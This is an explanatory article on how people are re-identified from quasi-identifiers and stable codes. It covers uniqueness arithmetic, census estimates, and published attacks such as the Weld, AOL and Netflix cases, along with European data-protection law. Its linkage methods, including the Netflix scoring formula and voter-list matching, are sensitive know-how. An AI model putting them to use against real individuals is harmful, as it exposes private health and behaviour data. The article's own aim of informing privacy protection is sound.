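# Re-identification from combinations of attributes, and why stable indirect identifiers are personal data

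## How a person can be identified without a name

Re-identification means finding out which person a supposedly anonymous record concerns. Hospitals, statistical offices and companies usually remove names before they pass on data about people. A combination of ordinary facts can still identify someone, although many have assumed that removing names was enough. Thousands of people may share a postcode or a birth date, but perhaps only one person has both, and anyone with a second list that contains those facts and a name can match it to the record. The same problem affects the codes websites use to recognise a returning phone and the notes AI assistants keep about their users.

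### A match between two tables

An imaginary district has nine adult residents. Its hospital deletes the names and addresses from six rows of patient data, then publishes the rows for researchers.

| Patient | Born | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1961 | F | 4021 | diabetes |
| 2 | 1961 | M | 4021 | asthma |
| 3 | 1978 | F | 4021 | depression |
| 4 | 1978 | F | 4021 | hypertension |
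| 5 | 1985 | M | 4023 | epilepsy |
| 6 | 1990 | F | 4023 | migraine |

The district's electoral roll is public. Eight of the nine adults are on it.

| Name | Born | Sex | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | 1961 | F | 4021 |
| Joan Pike | 1961 | F | 4023 |
| Tomas Lind | 1961 | M | 4021 |
| Carla Moss | 1978 | F | 4021 |
| Ines Holt | 1978 | F | 4021 |
| Peter Vance | 1985 | M | 4023 |
| Samir Aziz | 1985 | M | 4023 |
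| Ruth Keller | 1990 | F | 4023 |

Patient 1 is a woman born in 1961 with the postcode 4021. Three people on the roll were born that year: Anna Berg, Joan Pike and Tomas Lind. Tomas Lind is a man and Joan Pike lives in 4023, so only Anna Berg matches, which links her name to the diabetes in the first row. The same steps identify patient 2 as Tomas Lind and reveal his asthma.

The hospital had removed the *direct identifiers*, the values that identify one person on their own, such as a full name with an address or a national identity number. It had left year of birth, sex and postcode. These are *quasi-identifiers*, attributes that many people share but that help to isolate one person when combined. A *record* is all the values in a dataset that are known to concern the same person. It can span several rows, for example if Anna Berg visited the hospital twice and something in the table connects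 the visits. *Linkage* is matching records about the same person through the attributes that two datasets share, and here it led to re-identification.

Latanya Sweeney (1998), in *Three Computational Systems for Disclosing Medical Data in the Year 1999*, made this kind of match with real data. She compared the voting list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, with fields such as birth date, gender and ZIP code, which American health bodies commonly passed on to researchers and companies. She also found a Massachusetts governor's hospital record this way.

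The word "quasi-identifier" is usually credited to the statistician Tore Dalenius, in a 1986 article on census records. Bettini, Wang and Jajodia (2006), in *The Role of Quasi-identifiers in k-Anonymity Revisited*, say only that he "perhaps first introduced" it, and Samarati and Sweeney later wrote of characteristics "which we term quasi-identifiers", as though they had coined the word. The scope of the word matters more than its origin. Diagnosis is not a quasi-identifier in the example, because the roll does not list it, but it would become one for a colleague who knew that Anna Berg was diabetic. Bettini and colleagues found that some authors counted only the smallest set of attributes that picks somebody out. They argued that this was a mistake, and that the safe course is to count every attribute that outsiders could get from another source.

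### Unique in the table, unique in the district

A match can also point to the wrong person. Patient 5 is Samir Aziz, and his row is the only one in the hospital's table for a man born in 1985 and living in postcode 4023. Peter Vance was born in the same year and lives in the same postcode, but he has never been a patient. A neighbour who knows Peter Vance's sex, birth year and postcode finds the one row that fits and wrongly concludes that he has epilepsy.

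The row has *sample uniqueness*, meaning that nobody else in the dataset has that combination of values. It lacks *population uniqueness*, which would mean that nobody else in the population the dataset was drawn from has it either. Patient 6, who has migraine, is Mina Duarte, the ninth resident. She has the same year of birth and postcode as Ruth Keller but is not registered to vote, so Keller is the only woman on the roll born in 1990 in postcode 4023.

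| Patient | People who fit, in the hospital's table | On the roll | Among all nine residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The roll lists two candidates for patient 5, so the attacker can see that the match is uncertain, but there is no such warning for patient 6. Bettini and colleagues discuss attackers like this, who know only part of the population, and observe that they end up with false information. They therefore argue that anonymity should be measured against everyone who fits a row, whether or not the attacker knows them. Otherwise, they add, no table could ever pass, because for any row one can imagine an attacker who knows only one person who fits it. This seems the right way to measure anonymity, but it doesn't prevent the attacker from linking Ruth Keller to someone else's diagnosis.

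*Precision* and *recall* measure how well such an attacker does. Suppose the attacker names somebody whenever a row fits exactly one person on the roll. The attacker then makes three guesses, for patients 1, 2 and 6, and two are right. Precision is the share of guesses that are right, which here is two thirds. Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly names. Five of the six patients are on the roll and could in principle be found, so recall is two fifths.

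One can also grade the whole table by its worst row. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* defines a measure called k-map, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in the released data to match at least k people in the larger population. The hospital's table reaches only k = 1 because of patients 1 and 2. Without them it would reach k = 2, even though rows 5 and 6 would still be unique in the table.

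The attacker's knowledge of who is in the table can matter as much as any of these counts. Someone who knows that Samir Aziz was treated at the hospital, and that the table includes every patient, can identify him without an electoral roll, because only one row fits him and sample uniqueness is then enough. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) gives a similar example. It is a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the European Union's data-protection regulators. In the example, a research institute holds a table with patients' sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Anyone who knew those facts about a patient, and also knew that the patient was in the table, could link the patient to a row. The institute therefore has to ask whether such people, mostly friends and family, are likely ever to see the table.

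Patients 3 and 4 can't be matched definitely, because Carla Moss and Ines Holt each fit both rows. That may give them little protection. If both rows had contained "depression", and the attacker knew that they concerned two different people, the attacker would have learned both diagnoses without working out which row was whose. Sweeney also pointed out that a recipient who has narrowed a record down to ten people could visit or contact all ten, and could still telephone a hundred. Whether anybody would do this depends on what the record is worth.

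### Identification by description

The EDPB takes identifying people to mean distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. Distinguishing one person from all others is called *singling out*, whether or not anyone knows the person's name. In the EDPB's example, someone is watching a live camera feed of a street where several people are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. A guard could use that description to stop the right person. On a busier street, or an hour later, the same description might fit three people or nobody.

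A description in an ordinary sentence can also identify someone. *Personal Data*, a page of definitions from the CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, gives the example of a remark that "the son of the doctor living at 11 Belleville St. in Montpellier" is not doing well at school. The address narrows the search to one building, the profession to one household, and the family tie to the child, provided that the doctor has only one son. The remark is information about the boy, even though the address and profession given are the parent's. Sweeney found the same difficulty in doctors' letters. One of her examples mentions a patient who fell ill while serving as the American ambassador to England. A program that finds and replaces the patient's name would not change that sentence.

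Neither a unique row in a table nor a unique description in a sentence is enough on its own to show that a person can be identified. Under the EDPB's draft, a unique record is a reason to check whether anyone could really single out the person behind it. The example of Peter Vance's neighbour shows why this check is needed.

### Removing names, pseudonymising and anonymising

People often use these three expressions interchangeably. Knowing that names were removed from a file reveals little about whether the people in it can still be identified. Sweeney called data *de-identified* once somebody had deleted or replaced the explicit identifiers, and *anonymous* only if nobody could manipulate or link the data to identify any individual. By that standard, the hospital's table is de-identified but not anonymous.

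Pseudonymising replaces each name with a code. The hospital might publish "P-7731" instead of "Anna Berg" and keep a key, in a separate file, that connects the two. This is useful for research because next year's test results can be linked to this year's under the same code. The data is *pseudonymised* because someone can still trace the code back to the patient. Even if the hospital destroyed the key, someone could still identify Anna Berg by matching other details in her record against the electoral roll.

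Data are anonymous only when they no longer relate to an identified or identifiable person. Under European law, the test is whether someone could identify a person by *means reasonably likely to be used*, given the cost, the time, the available technology and the law. Identification need not be impossible, but according to the EDPB its likelihood must be insignificant in reality, and the answer can differ from one holder of the data to another. The European Commission says that de-identified, encrypted or pseudonymised data remain personal data if they can still be used to re-identify a person.

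### Codes that stay with a person

A dataset can single out a person even if it contains no birth dates or postcodes. Suppose a weather app generates a random string of digits when the phone's owner first opens it, stores the string on the phone and sends it to the company's server with every later request. The string encodes nothing about the owner, so no calculation could recover a name from it. But the company can still recognise on Thursday a phone that sent a request on Monday, and can show it a different advertisement.

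Such a string is a *stable indirect identifier*, a code or set of attributes that contains no name but stays with the same person over time, so that others can recognise them again. If the app generated a new string each time it was opened, the string could no longer link one visit to the next.

A second example is a customer number that was originally linked to a name. Suppose an online shop deletes the name and address of customer 48213 but leaves the number on five years of purchases. The number may still appear on an old invoice, in the courier's files or in a complaint email, and any of these leads back to the customer. Even if all of these are gone, the number still links the purchases into one record, and the next order under that number becomes part of it.

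Linking more entries in a record makes it easier to recognise, because each entry is another way it can differ from other records. The EDPB gives the example of a company that removes the direct identifiers from an app's location data but keeps a 24-hour track for each user. One track stays in the same residential building every weekday night and in the same commercial building during office hours. Anyone with that track can infer the user's home and workplace almost immediately, which they could not do from any single location point.

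The EDPB uses different terminology and lists a "reference code" among the direct identifiers, next to names and identity numbers. A separate term for such codes is still useful, because a stranger can learn a good deal about someone from a full name and address but nothing from a random code. The law covers these codes under either term. In another of the EDPB's examples, an advertising firm knows the visitors to several websites only by a pseudonym computed from the characteristics of their devices. The EDPB considers these visitors identified or identifiable because the firm uses the pseudonym to tell them apart and choose which adverts they see. The European Commission's examples of personal data include a cookie ID, the advertising identifier of a phone and a symbol by which a hospital uniquely identifies a person.

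### What the label "personal data" decides

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to personal data but not to *anonymous data*. It requires the *controller*, the person or body that decides why and how personal data are processed, to have a legal basis for using them, such as consent or a legal obligation. The controller must also tell people what it does with their data and may not keep them in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. People can ask for a copy of what the controller holds about them and, within limits, have it erased. If the hospital's six rows were anonymous, the GDPR would not stop the hospital from keeping them for ever or selling them to an insurer, and Anna Berg would have no right under it to see her row or have it deleted. Controllers therefore have a good reason to call their data "anonymous", but the EDPB warns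 them not to use that label, or "de-identified", while individuals are still identifiable. The GDPR also covers the process of anonymising, because it begins with personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for that step too and has to tell its patients about it.

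## How few attributes it takes: the arithmetic and the population counts

In the imaginary district, three of the nine adults had a combination of sex, year of birth and postcode that no other resident shared. Real postcode areas have thousands of residents, but most of them can still be unique when the full date of birth replaces the year, because there are many more possible birth dates than residents.

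### The chance of being alone

Take an area with n residents, and suppose that each of them falls at random into one of m equally likely combinations of values. Pick one resident. Each of the others has a chance of 1/m of landing in the same combination, and so a chance of 1 − 1/m of landing somewhere else. The resident is unique if all n − 1 others land somewhere else, and the probability of that is

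(1 − 1/m)^(n−1), or about e^(−n/m) when m is large.

The same number is the expected share of all residents who are unique. With 80 possible birth years, 365 days and two sexes, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations, almost six for every resident in an area of 10,000 people. Here n/m is 0.17, and the formula gives 84%. With 30,000 residents, it gives 60%.

| Facts besides the area | Combinations (m) | Unique among 10,000 | Unique among 30,000 |
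|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 80 | practically none | practically none |
| Sex, month and year of birth | 1,920 | 0.5% | practically none |
| Sex and full date of birth | 58,400 | 84% | 60% |

With year of birth alone, about 125 of the 10,000 residents share each value. Day of birth does the most to distinguish residents, since it multiplies the number of combinations by 365. Even an extra attribute with few possible values helps an attacker. If marital status had four equally common values and no connection with age, adding it would raise the 60% in the larger area to 88%.

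Cook, in *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, checked this kind of estimate with a short program. The program gave 9,330 people, the average population of an American ZIP code area, random birth dates and sexes. In ten runs, between 84.3% and 85.7% of them had a unique combination. Cook adds that another 7% can be narrowed down to two possibilities, but that figure counts pairs, not people. About 14% of residents therefore share their combination with exactly one other person, so almost everyone in such an area is either unique or one of two.

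### The same sum in bits

Privacy researchers often measure identifying facts in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, so a fact that is true of one person in eight carries three bits. In general, a fact with probability p carries −log2(p) bits. The bits of unrelated facts can be added because the probabilities of those facts multiply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calculates that a birthday without the year carries 8.51 bits. Sex adds one more bit, for a total of about 9.5.

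Picking out one person among 10,000 takes log2(10,000), or 13.3 bits. Sex and full birth date have 58,400 possible combinations, so together they supply log2(58,400), or 15.8 bits. That is 2.5 bits more than needed for 10,000 people and about one bit more than needed for 30,000.

Identifying most people takes more bits than the minimum needed to give each resident a different combination. With exactly as many possible combinations as residents, the formula gives a unique share of e^(−1), or 37%. The other residents share a combination with someone, because some combinations stay empty while others hold two or more people. One extra bit raises the unique share to 61%, three raise it to 88%, and about seven raise it to 99%.

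Under a popular rule, 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, since two to the power of 33 is a little over eight billion. EFF gives the example of ZIP code 40203 in Louisville, Kentucky, which had 452 residents. Knowing that someone lives there provides 23.8 bits. Adding their birthday and sex brings the total to 33.3, at which point, according to EFF, "we can probably say exactly who the person is". "Probably" is only just right, because if 452 people are spread over 730 combinations of birthday and sex, about 54% of them would have a combination that no other resident shares.

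### Crowded postcodes and college towns

People are not spread evenly, and differences in population between areas can alone change the result a lot. Suppose one area has 2,000 residents and another has 38,000. The formula gives 71% unique for the average population of 20,000, but 54% overall when applied to each area separately, because 95% of the people live in the larger one. One of Cook's readers got about 64% for the United States by assuming 25,000 people per ZIP code instead of 9,330. Cook suggested that both population figures could be right, if the average ZIP code is small but the average person lives in a large one.

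The blog God Plays Dice divided 300 million Americans evenly among 1.9 billion combinations of birth date, ZIP code and sex, which gives 0.16 people per combination. At that density, the formula puts the share of people with a unique combination at 85%. A count using the actual sizes and ages of ZIP code populations puts it at 63%, so the uneven distribution reduces the share of people an attacker can single out by about 20 percentage points on average.

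A fact also adds less information, on average, when it is correlated with one already known. A star sign carries 3.58 bits by itself but adds nothing for someone who already knows the birthday. For someone who knows only that the birthday is in December, learning that the person is a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits, by EFF's calculation.

Correlation between attributes, however, makes people who break the pattern easier to identify. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes the ZIP code of a university campus in New York State where 4,666 of 5,418 residents were aged 19 to 24. A 70-year-old there would be much easier to identify than a student. The paper also mentions an Illinois town with only two black women. Many Americans are black and about half are women, so neither attribute would look identifying in a national table.

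An average number of bits therefore doesn't show how many people have common combinations of attributes and how many have rare ones. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) calculated in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* that, with the same average of 40 bits and a population the size of the world's, an attacker could correctly identify 99% of people or only 45%, depending on how people are distributed across the combinations. The 33-bit rule assumes that every combination is equally common, an assumption they call "often largely incorrect".

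### Counting Americans

In the best-known estimate in this field, Sweeney calculated that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million in the 1990 census) were likely to be unique by ZIP code, sex and date of birth. She estimated that the share falls to 53% if ZIP code is replaced by town, and to 18% if it is replaced by county.

The census tables Sweeney used gave the number of residents of each ZIP code in eight age groups, such as 19 to 24, but no birth dates. She compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, six years, 365 days and two sexes make 4,380 combinations. If a group had no more people than combinations, she counted all of them as likely to be unique; otherwise she counted none.

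Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got 63%. His tables were finer, with separate counts of males and females at each year of age in 33,233 ZIP code areas. He assumed that births fall evenly over the year and applied the formula above to each of these small groups, with m = 365. For example, among 100 men of the same age in one ZIP code, the formula gives 76 with a unique birthday.

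| Facts besides sex | Sweeney, 1990 census | Golle, 2000 census |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code, full date of birth | 87% | 63.3% |
| County, full date of birth | 18% | 14.8% |
| ZIP code, month and year of birth | 3.7% | 4.2% |

Golle also analysed the 1990 data and got 61%, so the ten years between the censuses do not explain the gap. He wrote that he could not account for it without more detail on Sweeney's method. He guessed that the 1990 data were the cause, because the full 1990 census could not be queried by ZIP code, and the sample that could be queried that way gave ages only in five-year bands.

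Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule seems to be a better explanation when checked against the formula, as one of Cook's readers also suspected. When a group has exactly as many people as possible combinations, her rule counts all of them as unique, while the formula gives 37%. The largest ZIP code in which she counted every resident as unique had 48,549 people. Even if they had been spread perfectly evenly across the combinations, only about 42% would have been unique.

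In crowded groups, the rule undercounts instead. The 4,666 students on the New York campus were over the limit of 4,380, so Sweeney counted none of them as unique, although the formula would make about a third unique. This fits the last row of the table, where only month and year of birth are used. A great many groups are then over the limit, and Sweeney's figure is slightly lower than Golle's. *How unique am I?*, on Sweeney's own project site AboutMyInfo, now describes the 87% as "at most". Golle's 63% is the better estimate of how many Americans are unique on these three facts.

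People who are not unique may still share their attributes with only a few others. Golle found that 14.8% of Americans were unique by county, sex and birth date, but 43.6% were in groups of five or fewer, rising to 63% among those over 60. With year of birth in place of the full date, only 0.2% were unique by ZIP code, sex and birth year, and the median person under 50 shared the combination with about 200 people. Golle recommends that a man willing to give false details on a form claim to be 21 and from Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, where 4,099 others would match that description.

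### Long records with few entries

A dataset holds one birth date, sex and postcode for each person, but a phone or payment card adds a new entry every time its owner uses it. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them (Schneier, 2013, *Identifying People from Mobile Phone Location Data*).

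*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli, Singh and colleagues, 2015) did the same with three months of card purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The records had no names or account numbers, only a shop, a day and a price for each purchase. The researchers drew a few random purchases from each customer's record and counted how many records in the dataset contained all of them. The shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of customers. Adding the rough price raised the share by 22% on average.

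The paper's imaginary customer, Scott, went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. Suppose a stranger has a one in 100 chance of having used the same shop as Scott on a given day, which is a high estimate for a country with 10,000 shops. The chance of matching two unrelated purchases is then one in 10,000, so about 110 of the 1.1 million customers would match by accident. For four purchases, the chance is one in 100 million, and the expected number of accidental matches is about 0.01. Real purchases are related, because neighbours use the same shops on the same days, which is presumably one reason the measured figure is 90% rather than 99%.

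Such records are *sparse*, meaning that each customer's purchases cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 900,000 possible combinations of shop and day in three months. Two customers' records therefore seldom overlap much, even if both customers go to the most popular supermarket in town.

Sparseness also explains why blurring the data helped so little. The researchers merged neighbouring shops into clusters of 350, widened the day to a period of 15 days and rounded the prices. Four purchases then singled out fewer than 15% of customers, but ten singled out more than 80%. Each blurred purchase carries fewer bits of information, but an attacker can make up for that by learning a few more purchases, whereas a table of birth dates soon runs out of columns.

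### Does a bigger crowd hide people?

These customers were all unique within a sample of 1.1 million. Khaled El Emam, a privacy researcher writing for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, objected that this is weak evidence of how many people are unique in a country of 22 million. He simulated a population of that size, drew a 5% sample, and concluded that 90% of the sample could appear unique even if less than 1% of the population was.

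Suppose, as an extreme case, that everybody in the country has exactly one double with an identical record, so nobody is unique. In a 5% sample, a person's double is missing 95% of the time, so 95% of the people in the sample look unique.

El Emam was right that sample uniqueness can mislead in this way, but it does so only if real records come in identical pairs. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested whether they do in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, measuring uniqueness in increasingly large samples of the phone locations of one million people. With three known points, uniqueness fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million.

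They then tried El Emam's method on the same data. With two known points, 86% of a sample of 200,000 people were unique. If each non-unique person in the full million matched exactly one other person, 30% of the million would have to be unique to produce that 86%. The real figure was about 70%. They also proved that his method always gives the lowest uniqueness consistent with the sample, which makes it a poor guide to the likely value.

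For a country of 60 million, their statistical model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people. They also derived a lower bound that depends less on the model. Uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line that continues the slope measured near one million people must run below the true curve. At 60 million, that line gives a lower bound of 22% for four points and 87% for five. The proof assumes that people's movements are independent of one another once large patterns such as commuting are accounted for. Households that travel together would weaken the proof somewhat.

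These are phone records, and nobody seems to have measured the same thing in card records. Farzanehfar and colleagues expect a similar pattern in other long, sparse records. If so, the card figure for a whole country would be below 90% but far above 1%.

### Estimating uniqueness from a sample

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye had proposed a model in July 2019 to address the sampling problem for ordinary tables of demographic facts. Imperial College London announced their paper in *Anonymising personal data ‘not enough to protect privacy’, shows new study* (2019). A company that publishes a small part of its data can argue that any match might be a coincidence, as it was for Peter Vance's neighbour. The model estimates how likely such a coincidence is.

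It first estimates from the sample how common each value is, for example how many people are divorced. It then models how the attributes go together with a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. This gives a probability p for any combination of values, including combinations that occur once in the sample or never. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares a person's combination is (1 − p)^(n−1). This is the formula from the beginning of the section with p in place of 1/m, so it no longer requires all combinations to be equally common. In a country of ten million, if p is one in ten million, a person with the combination has a 37% chance of being the only one. If p is one in a hundred million, the chance is 90%.

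The researchers used 210 datasets from five sources. According to Slashdot's *You're Very Easy To Track Down*, ZIP code, sex and birth date would on average locate an American correctly 81% of the time, and 15 demographic attributes would locate a Massachusetts resident 99.98% of the time. TechCentral.ie reported 86% for ZIP code, sex, birth date and marital status.

The 81% is probably higher than Golle's 63% because the two measure different things. Golle counted only people who are unique. A figure for correct identification also includes lucky guesses, so each member of a pair counts as half a success and each member of a trio as a third. In the imaginary district, three of the nine adults are unique and the other six form pairs. Uniqueness is therefore one third, while the expected share of correct identifications is (3 + 6 × ½)/9, or two thirds. On the even-spread arithmetic, a population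 in which 63% are unique gives 80% correct identifications, close to the model's 81%.

Some objections to the 2019 paper concerned access. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2019) pointed out that only bona fide researchers can use the medical datasets in question, and only for defined purposes, and thought public social-media data much riskier. This is a fair point about who could attempt an attack, but it does not change the paper's estimate of uniqueness.

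The other limits are technical, and the three researchers themselves listed several in 2025. The model handles only exact matches, so the 99.98% figure applies only when an attacker knows all 15 values and both files record them identically. The model suits tables with a few columns, such as census records, but not shopping histories. It also needs a sample of the data, which outsiders can rarely get.

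### A scaling law

The 2025 paper avoids the last problem by working from results that other researchers have published. If a test correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the scaling law predicts that it will identify 21% in a group of 10,000.

It needs two numbers to draw such a curve: the average number of bits, and what the paper calls *tail complexity*, which describes how much of the population has rare combinations. If all combinations are equally common, a growing population eventually puts several people in each one, and the number of unique people falls towards zero. If there is a heavy tail of rare combinations, newcomers keep bringing new ones, so the number of unique people keeps rising even as their share of the population shrinks.

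Rocher and colleagues checked the law against 476 curves from real and synthetic data. When they fitted it to the first tenth of a dataset and predicted the whole, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching of table entries and 4 for sparse records such as phone calls. For methods that match noisy information, such as photographs of faces, the typical error was 10 points. When they fitted the law to only the first thousandth, typical errors were between 23 and 33 points.

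Programs that recognise authors by their writing did well among 100 people, but the law predicts that their accuracy will fall rapidly in larger groups. It predicts a slower fall for Google's facial recognition system, FaceNet, which should correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph in a gallery of all 7.5 billion humans. The tests involved at most a million faces, so this forecast extrapolates to a gallery more than 7,000 times larger. The prediction that accuracy falls more slowly for faces than for writing style is more trustworthy than the 62% figure.

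The averages also hide individual cases. According to the paper, a success rate of 5% still means that some people are identifiable, and the law provides no way to tell which ones.

### A unique record still needs a name

None of these counts involved identifying anyone by name. When *Unique in the shopping mall* describes a customer as "reidentified", it means that only one record matches the known purchases, which the researchers had taken from the record itself. To find a particular customer, someone must already know where that person shopped on particular days. An article on the BMJ's blog made this criticism of the study and added that contracts and security controls usually protect such data and make attempts at reidentification less likely.

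Named data to match against is much easier to get for some attributes than for others. For birth date, sex and ZIP code, Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list, which covered 54,805 voters, for twenty dollars. No public register lists everyone's purchases, but an employer who reimburses travel expenses has receipts from each employee who travels, and four receipts may be enough to re-identify that employee.

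## Attacks that put names to records, and tests of how often they succeed

Someone who attacks a real file has to work with incomplete lists, old addresses and typing errors, which the population counts don't account for. Published attacks show how often an attacker can match a record to a name, and some also show how often the name is right. Most of these attacks involve data about Americans, partly because voter lists and other public records are cheap in the United States.

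### The governor's hospital record

In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which insures state employees, gave researchers hospital data on about 135,000 patients. It had deleted names and addresses but left in birth dates, sexes and five-digit ZIP codes. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, searched the file for Governor William Weld, whose birth date and Cambridge address were public. According to the law professor Paul Ohm, six people on the Cambridge voter list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. One hospital record matched his birth date, sex and ZIP code, and Sweeney sent it to Weld's office.

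Barth-Jones (2012) argues in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the voter list could not prove the match. The list held 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000 people, so an unregistered man in Weld's ZIP code could have shared his birth date, and the hospital record could have been that man's. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in the ZIP code. The chance that at least one of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is 1 − (364/365)^173, or about 38%. Barth-Jones allowed for slightly fewer men and put the risk of a false match at about 35%.

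That figure looks too high. The voter list had already ruled out every other registered man, so only an unregistered man could have been Weld's double. Barth-Jones himself estimated that about 35% of Cambridge adults were missing from the list, which would be about 61 of the 174 men. The chance that at least one of those 61 shared Weld's birthday is about 15%. The double would also have needed a record in the state employees' file, and Weld's own record would have had to be missing from it.

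Barth-Jones accepts that the record was Weld's, but because anyone could check it against news reports, with or without a voter list. Weld had collapsed in front of cameras at a graduation ceremony in May 1996. Newspapers reported which hospital treated him, that he had a stress test, and that he went home the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. His age also made him easier to single out than a younger man. About a thousand 20-year-old men lived in the same ZIP code, near Harvard, and only 6% of them would have had a date of birth that none of the others shared.

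Krzyzanowski and Manson (2022), in *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor Provision*, reply that someone who targets a particular person already knows things about them, and that up to 29,000 Cambridge residents were still exposed. That number comes from Barth-Jones's own calculation of how many people on the voter list had a unique combination of the three facts. It is an upper limit, because few of them would also have been in the hospital file.

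The two sides assume different attackers. One is a colleague or former spouse, who often knows that somebody was in hospital and roughly why, as people across Massachusetts knew about Weld. The other is a stranger who wants to put names to thousands of records and, without such knowledge, has to rely on the list.

### Search logs and film ratings

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of about 657,000 users for research. It had replaced each username with a number, but used the same number for all of a user's queries, so the number was a stable indirect identifier. Two *New York Times* reporters worked out who one woman was by reading her queries, without needing a second table to match them against, and she confirmed it. Her queries included the name of her town and her own name, according to *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*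 (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011). AOL's chief technology officer left, and the company dismissed the person responsible for the release.

The reporters wanted a story and named one person, so the case provides no success rate. El Emam and colleagues call this kind of identification "somewhat trivial", because people often search for their own names and for places near home. They are criticizing AOL's poor protection, but their reasoning also suggests that the reporters could have identified many others.

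Two months later Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better recommendation program. Each record listed a subscriber's films, ratings and dates under a number. Netflix said publicly that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own records, because it had released only a small sample and had altered some of the data.

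Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, wrote a program to find a subscriber's record from a few films that an acquaintance might know about. It compares the known films with every record in the file and gives each record a score. In simplified notation, each known film adds

(1 / log n) × (e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30))

to the score of a record that contains it. Here n is the number of subscribers who rated the film, r is the difference between the two ratings in stars, and d is the difference between the two dates in days.

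The first factor gives rare films more weight, so a film that 100 subscribers rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 rated. The second factor allows for mistakes. If the rating and the date are both exactly right, each term in the bracket is 1. A rating that is wrong by one star reduces its term to 0.51, and a date that is wrong by two weeks reduces its term to 0.63. A wrong guess therefore lowers a record's score but doesn't rule the record out, whereas an exact match like the one Sweeney used for Weld fails if a single digit is wrong.

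The program then accepts the best-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second best by at least one and a half times the standard deviation of all the scores. This matters because about seven in eight Netflix subscribers were not in the file, and one of them might resemble somebody who was. To test the rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the program again, and it reported with high probability that the target was missing.

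The program could single out 99% of records from eight films and their dates, even when two of the films were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two films with dates correct to within three days were enough. Without any dates, it singled out 84% of subscribers from eight films outside the 500 most popular, two of which could be wrong.

These trials, like the counts of card purchases, took their clues from the records themselves and did not identify anyone by name. To test a real attack, Narayanan and Shmatikov used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often post under their own names. The site's terms restricted automated copying, so they tried only a few dozen users. Two of them matched a Netflix record, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations. The gap was no more than 2 for nearly all the others. One of the two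 matched records revealed opinions on political and religious films that the user had not rated on IMDb.

Nobody outside the project confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are unlikely to be coincidence. The researchers had firmer evidence from some acquaintances who showed them their ratings on the Netflix site. Two of these acquaintances were in the published file. Netflix had altered at most one of 306 ratings for one of them and five of 229 for the other, too few to prevent identification. The study led to action by the US Federal Trade Commission and a lawsuit that Netflix settled.

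### Volunteers, patients and Medicare claims

The Personal Genome Project publishes volunteers' DNA and medical histories online, listing each volunteer under a number. In *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013) examined whether people could be identified from their full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, which critics such as Barth-Jones had questioned. They copied all 1,130 public profiles and found that 579 gave all three.

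Voter registrations bought from a data broker gave a single matching name for 130 profiles, and a public-records website did so for 156. The volunteers' own uploads gave 103 names, because some DNA files had the person's name in the file name. Together, these sources gave names for 241 of the 579 profiles (42%). The project's staff compared the names with their own list and found 84% correct, or up to 97% counting nicknames such as Jim for James.

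The file names are unrelated to quasi-identifiers. It is hard to say how many of the 241 names did depend on quasi-identifiers, because the overlaps that the paper reports between the three sources imply at least 286 different names. The accuracy of each source is clearer. Of the 130 names from the voter data, 121 (93%) were right, although the data covered only about 72% of registered voters. In this test, the attackers missed many people because the list was incomplete, but they seldom named the wrong person. That is good evidence against Barth-Jones's fear that gaps in a list would make a large share of the matches wrong, at least when the file contains full birth dates.

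The Personal Genome Project had not promised its volunteers anonymity. Madeleine Ball of the project wrote in a comment on Schneier's post *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) that the project describes itself as "non-anonymous" and advises people uncomfortable with being identifiable to consider leaving.

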